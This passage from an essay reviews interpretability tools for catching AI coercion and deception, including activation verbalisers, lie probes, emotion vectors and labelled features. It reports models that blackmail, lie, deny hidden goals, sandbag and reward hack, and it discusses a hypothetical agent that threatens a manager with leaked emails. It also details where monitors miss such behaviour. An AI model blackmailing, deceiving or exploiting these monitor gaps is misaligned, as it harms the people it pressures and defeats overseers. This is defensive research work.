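where V is the model that writes the text and R is the one that reconstructs the vector. If the text leaves out something important about h, the reconstruction suffers, so V learns to include it. On the same kind of scale that McGrath and colleagues used for numerical concepts, where 1 is perfect, the tools reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so V could in principle learn a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first train both models on summaries of ordinary text, then penalise V for drifting too far from its starting point.

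They also checked whether the descriptions correspond to something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, the description suggested that it planned to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

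This method's great advantage for detecting coercion is that nobody has to define the concept or collect labelled examples first. The text might mention leverage over the manager, or only that the manager tends to approve invoices after a reference to the emails, which would be enough for an auditor even without the word "coercion". Similarly, *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations, so an auditor could ask what the agent expects the manager to do.

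The main weakness is confabulation, meaning that the text contains false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the specifics are wrong. For a passage about a royal dynasty, the text might name a king whom the passage never mentions. They therefore give more weight to claims that recur over several neighbouring words. But a threat and a warning can share a theme and differ only in a detail. "The emails will get out unless the manager approves" is a threat if the agent would leak them and a warning if an outsider would.

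An auditor also has to find out whether the model will act on what the text describes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved way of reading concepts out of a language model's middle layers. A somewhat similar method revealed Leela's forgotten puzzles, in which Leela computed many winning lines that its last layers overrode. A language model might likewise consider blackmail and reject it. We would want a model to be able to do this, so an alarm that went off whenever a model considered blackmail would be a nuisance.

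### Probes that detect lies

Probes give a score instead of a description, so they take little enough compute to run on every step an agent takes. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, avoids having to define deception by training probes on the narrower category of statements that the model believes are false. In most of its 163,016 training transcripts, the evidence of this belief is that the statement contradicts something established earlier in the same text.

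To check an agent, they add a question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They then write both possible answers themselves and calculate

contrast = probe's score for one answer − probe's score for the other

If the agent has secretly pursued another task, "No" is a lie and "Yes" is true, while the reverse holds for an honest agent. Comparing the probe's scores for the two answers cancels out anything that raises or lowers its scores across the whole transcript. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used similar follow-up questions with simpler probes in 2025.

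On one collection of agent tasks, the best probe had a 98.7% chance of ranking a step from a hidden side task above an innocent step, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The advantage was larger at a strict threshold. On one large model, with the threshold set so that 1% of innocent steps raised a false alarm, a probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a strong text monitor did. However, the researchers had instructed these agents to pursue the hidden task, so the agents probably represented it as something the user hadn't asked for. The researchers also chose the threshold using the test data, but in real use one has to set it beforehand.

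Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested lies that nobody could detect from the text alone. One model had learned to steer business customers towards an invented cloud provider, "Bird Labs", and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with customers on a free plan. When business customers asked about the hidden goal, the probe caught 94% of the false denials, with a 2% false-alarm rate. When free customers asked, it caught only 2%. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when serving free customers. An auditor who asked only as a free customer would therefore miss almost all of the false denials.

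Another model had learned to do badly at mathematics on purpose and to deny it. The probe did little better than chance on these denials, ranking a false one above an honest one 63% of the time. This rose to 93% when the model's context included an example of its own behaviour. So training can apparently give a model a habit without giving it the belief that it has that habit.

We can ask an agent whether it has threatened anyone and use a probe to check whether the answer is a lie, but a denial is a lie only if the agent classifies its message as a threat. If the purchasing agent has only learned that mentioning the emails helps, the probe would register its denial as sincere. Hollinsworth and colleagues say explicitly that they don't try to detect deceptive intent or statements that are true but misleading, and an effective blackmail note may contain nothing false.

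There are also probes for related concepts. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when a model cheats to get a high score. The reading list *Monitoring concepts* includes work by Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana that uses linear probes to track persuasion through a conversation. Persuasion is probably closer to manipulation than lying is, but an honest salesperson also persuades people, so a persuasion probe alone couldn't distinguish the hint from the discount.

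### False alarms and new settings

A probe can rank examples very well and still miss many deceptive runs when false alarms must be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by agents had a 97.9% chance of ranking a deceptive example above a neutral one. When the researchers set the threshold to allow 2% false alarms on neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. The study ran transcripts from Gemini through a different, openly available model and probed that model's activations. This method is useful when an agent's own activations are unavailable, but it cannot detect a plan that exists only in Gemini's activations.

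Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high for an agent that takes many steps. Suppose a company's agents take a million innocent steps and 100 coercive ones, and a probe with that rate catches 90 of the coercive steps. It also flags 10,000 innocent steps, so only about one alarm in 112 is real. Someone would have to review all the alarms or pass them to a slower, more accurate monitor.

Thresholds also tend not to carry over to new data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) studied probes for harmful requests. The probes ranked requests about equally well after further training had changed the underlying model, but a threshold chosen on one set of prompts didn't work on another. On an independent set, they flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that only sounded harmful. LoGos made a similar mistake when it called a move atari because the position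 looked like atari. A coercion probe might flag an email about a kidnapping film and miss a threat phrased as a polite remark about the manager's reputation.

Earlier probes for truth had a related problem. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann found such probes failed on simple changes like adding "not" to a sentence, perhaps because they had learned features that only accompanied truth in the training data. The best check for this would follow Chen and colleagues' approach to atari, using pairs of messages that differ in one decisive detail. For example, both messages could mention the same emails and deadline, but the sender would control the leak in only one. A probe that separated such pairs on new topics would be much stronger evidence of a concept of coercion than one that separates blackmail notes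 from ordinary mail.

### How desperation affects blackmail

The best causal evidence about blackmail concerns an emotion. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They ran the stories back through the model and recorded which activations went with each emotion. To check that the resulting vectors tracked more than certain words, they used prompts that differed only in a number. When a user reported taking a painkiller, raising the dose to a dangerous level made the "afraid" vector more active and the "calm" vector less active.

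In the blackmail scenario, activation of the "desperate" vector rose as the model considered how little time it had and decided on blackmail, and returned to normal when it went back to ordinary emails. The researchers then steered the model by changing its activations, to test whether these vectors affected its behavior. Without steering, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios, though the released version rarely does. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, adding "calm" lowered it, and reducing "nervous" also raised it.

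A moderate amount of the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its own leverage. In Schelling's terms, the model did the harm instead of threatening it. Because different emotion vectors had different effects, it is unlikely that just any disturbance of the activations leads to blackmail.

This evidence is stronger than most of the evidence on Leela's threat features, because the researchers changed the internal state and saw the harmful behaviour change across many runs. They also derived the direction from stories about a named emotion, whereas Sandmann and colleagues calculated theirs from the consequences of moves. But the vector represents desperation, which is a reason for making a threat, not the threat itself, and steering with it also made the model cheat more often on impossible programming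 tasks.

Anthropic suggests using such vectors as an early warning, since desperation could precede many kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed in advance. This could work, but the vector also responds to other people's emotions. It became active when the model read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair quiet, so an agent that handles customer complaints would trigger the warning constantly. The warning would also miss agents that coerce someone without desperation, as the purchasing agent would if hints had worked well in training.

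In the programming tasks, turning up "desperate" sometimes led the model to cheat while its written reasoning remained composed and methodical. Someone reading the text might still have noticed the cheating, but would have found no trace of what was pushing the model towards it.

### When a feature has the right name

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether researchers could detect deception by finding a feature labelled "deception" and monitoring it. The test used a party game in which players belong to secret teams. Each model received a made-up record of several rounds in which it was the hidden leader of one team, and the other players then asked which side it was on. Telling the truth would probably lose the game, and all 38 models lied at least once.

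The researchers ran some of these lies through a tool that breaks a model's activations into features, much as Lin and colleagues did for BT4. Another language model had labelled the features. Those labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive in most of the lies, and the only expected feature that was reliably active was one for secrecy in interactions. In a larger model, the researchers turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down, and it kept lying. As a comparison, they turned down a feature for bananas, which stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

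These results are preliminary, with between 2 and 30 trials per model, and a lie in a game of hidden roles is closer to a poker bluff than to fraud. Still, they show that a feature's label doesn't guarantee that the feature is involved in the behavior it names. A feature that is active on articles about misinformation could easily be labeled "deception" even if it plays no part when the model itself lies. The name of Stockfish's threats() function raised the same issue. According to the notes in *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic has found features in Claude Mythos Preview labeled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", among others. Before relying on these features, researchers would want to know how often they are active when the model manipulates someone and how often they are active when it only reads about manipulation.

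DeLeeuw and colleagues got better results when they ignored the features' labels. In an insider-trading scenario, the overall pattern of feature activity separated responses that made the illegal trade from refusals. But the features that differed most concerned subjects such as securities regulation and the code for executing trades, so the pattern may only show whether a response contains a trade. The later success of Hollinsworth and colleagues suggests that the activations contain usable information about lying, but that choosing a single feature by its label is a poor way to find it.

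### What each detector would miss

An auditor could use a concept probe, read the agent's stated reasoning, or test the plan's effects by checking whether the message still works on a recipient who doesn't fear the agent. The table gives my best guess at how each method would perform on variations of the purchasing agent's plan. I assume the probe was trained on clear cases of threats and knowing lies.

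| What the agent does | Concept probe | Stated reasoning | Test of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes that it will use the emails as leverage, then hints at a leak | Probably catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Makes the same hint after harmless-looking reasoning | May catch it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Has learned that mentioning the emails works, without classifying this as a threat | Probably misses it | Probably misses it | Catches it |
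| Threatens a manager who would have approved anyway | May catch it | Catches it if the agent writes it down | Misses it, unless the agent expected fear to matter |
| Invents an outsider who will leak the emails | May catch the lie | Catches it if the agent writes it down | Misses it |
| Gives a sincere warning about a real outsider | May raise a false alarm | Probably clears it | Clears it, if the manager understands the warning |

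Soares's argument is about the case in the third row, and only the test of effects does well there. But that test is also the hardest to run on a language model. One could have another language model play the manager, once with a reason to fear the agent and once without. The result would then depend on how realistically that model plays a frightened manager, and the auditor would have to know about the emails to set up the comparison.

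The fifth row shows why it helps to combine detectors. The test of effects misses the invented outsider because the manager doesn't fear the agent, but the message contains a statement the agent knows is false, which the probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues are designed to detect. The gap in the fourth row is harder to close. If the agent has no label for its threat and the threat makes no difference, all three detectors may miss it, though the manager has then lost little.

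Using a detector in training can make it less reliable, as happened in Ofria's simulation. If developers penalise an agent whenever its reasoning mentions leverage, the agent may learn to avoid the word while still hinting at it. A probe could become unreliable in the same way if training changes the activations it reads.

Mickens (2026) argues in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* that no monitor that relies on a model's language, whether written or extracted from its activations, can be complete. He recommends tracking everything the model produces and deciding in advance which parts of a system it must never influence. Such a rule could block the purchasing agent's scheduled job that publishes the emails on Friday, whatever the agent's reasons for creating it. The rule couldn't block the hint to the manager, because writing to the manager is part of the agent's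 work.
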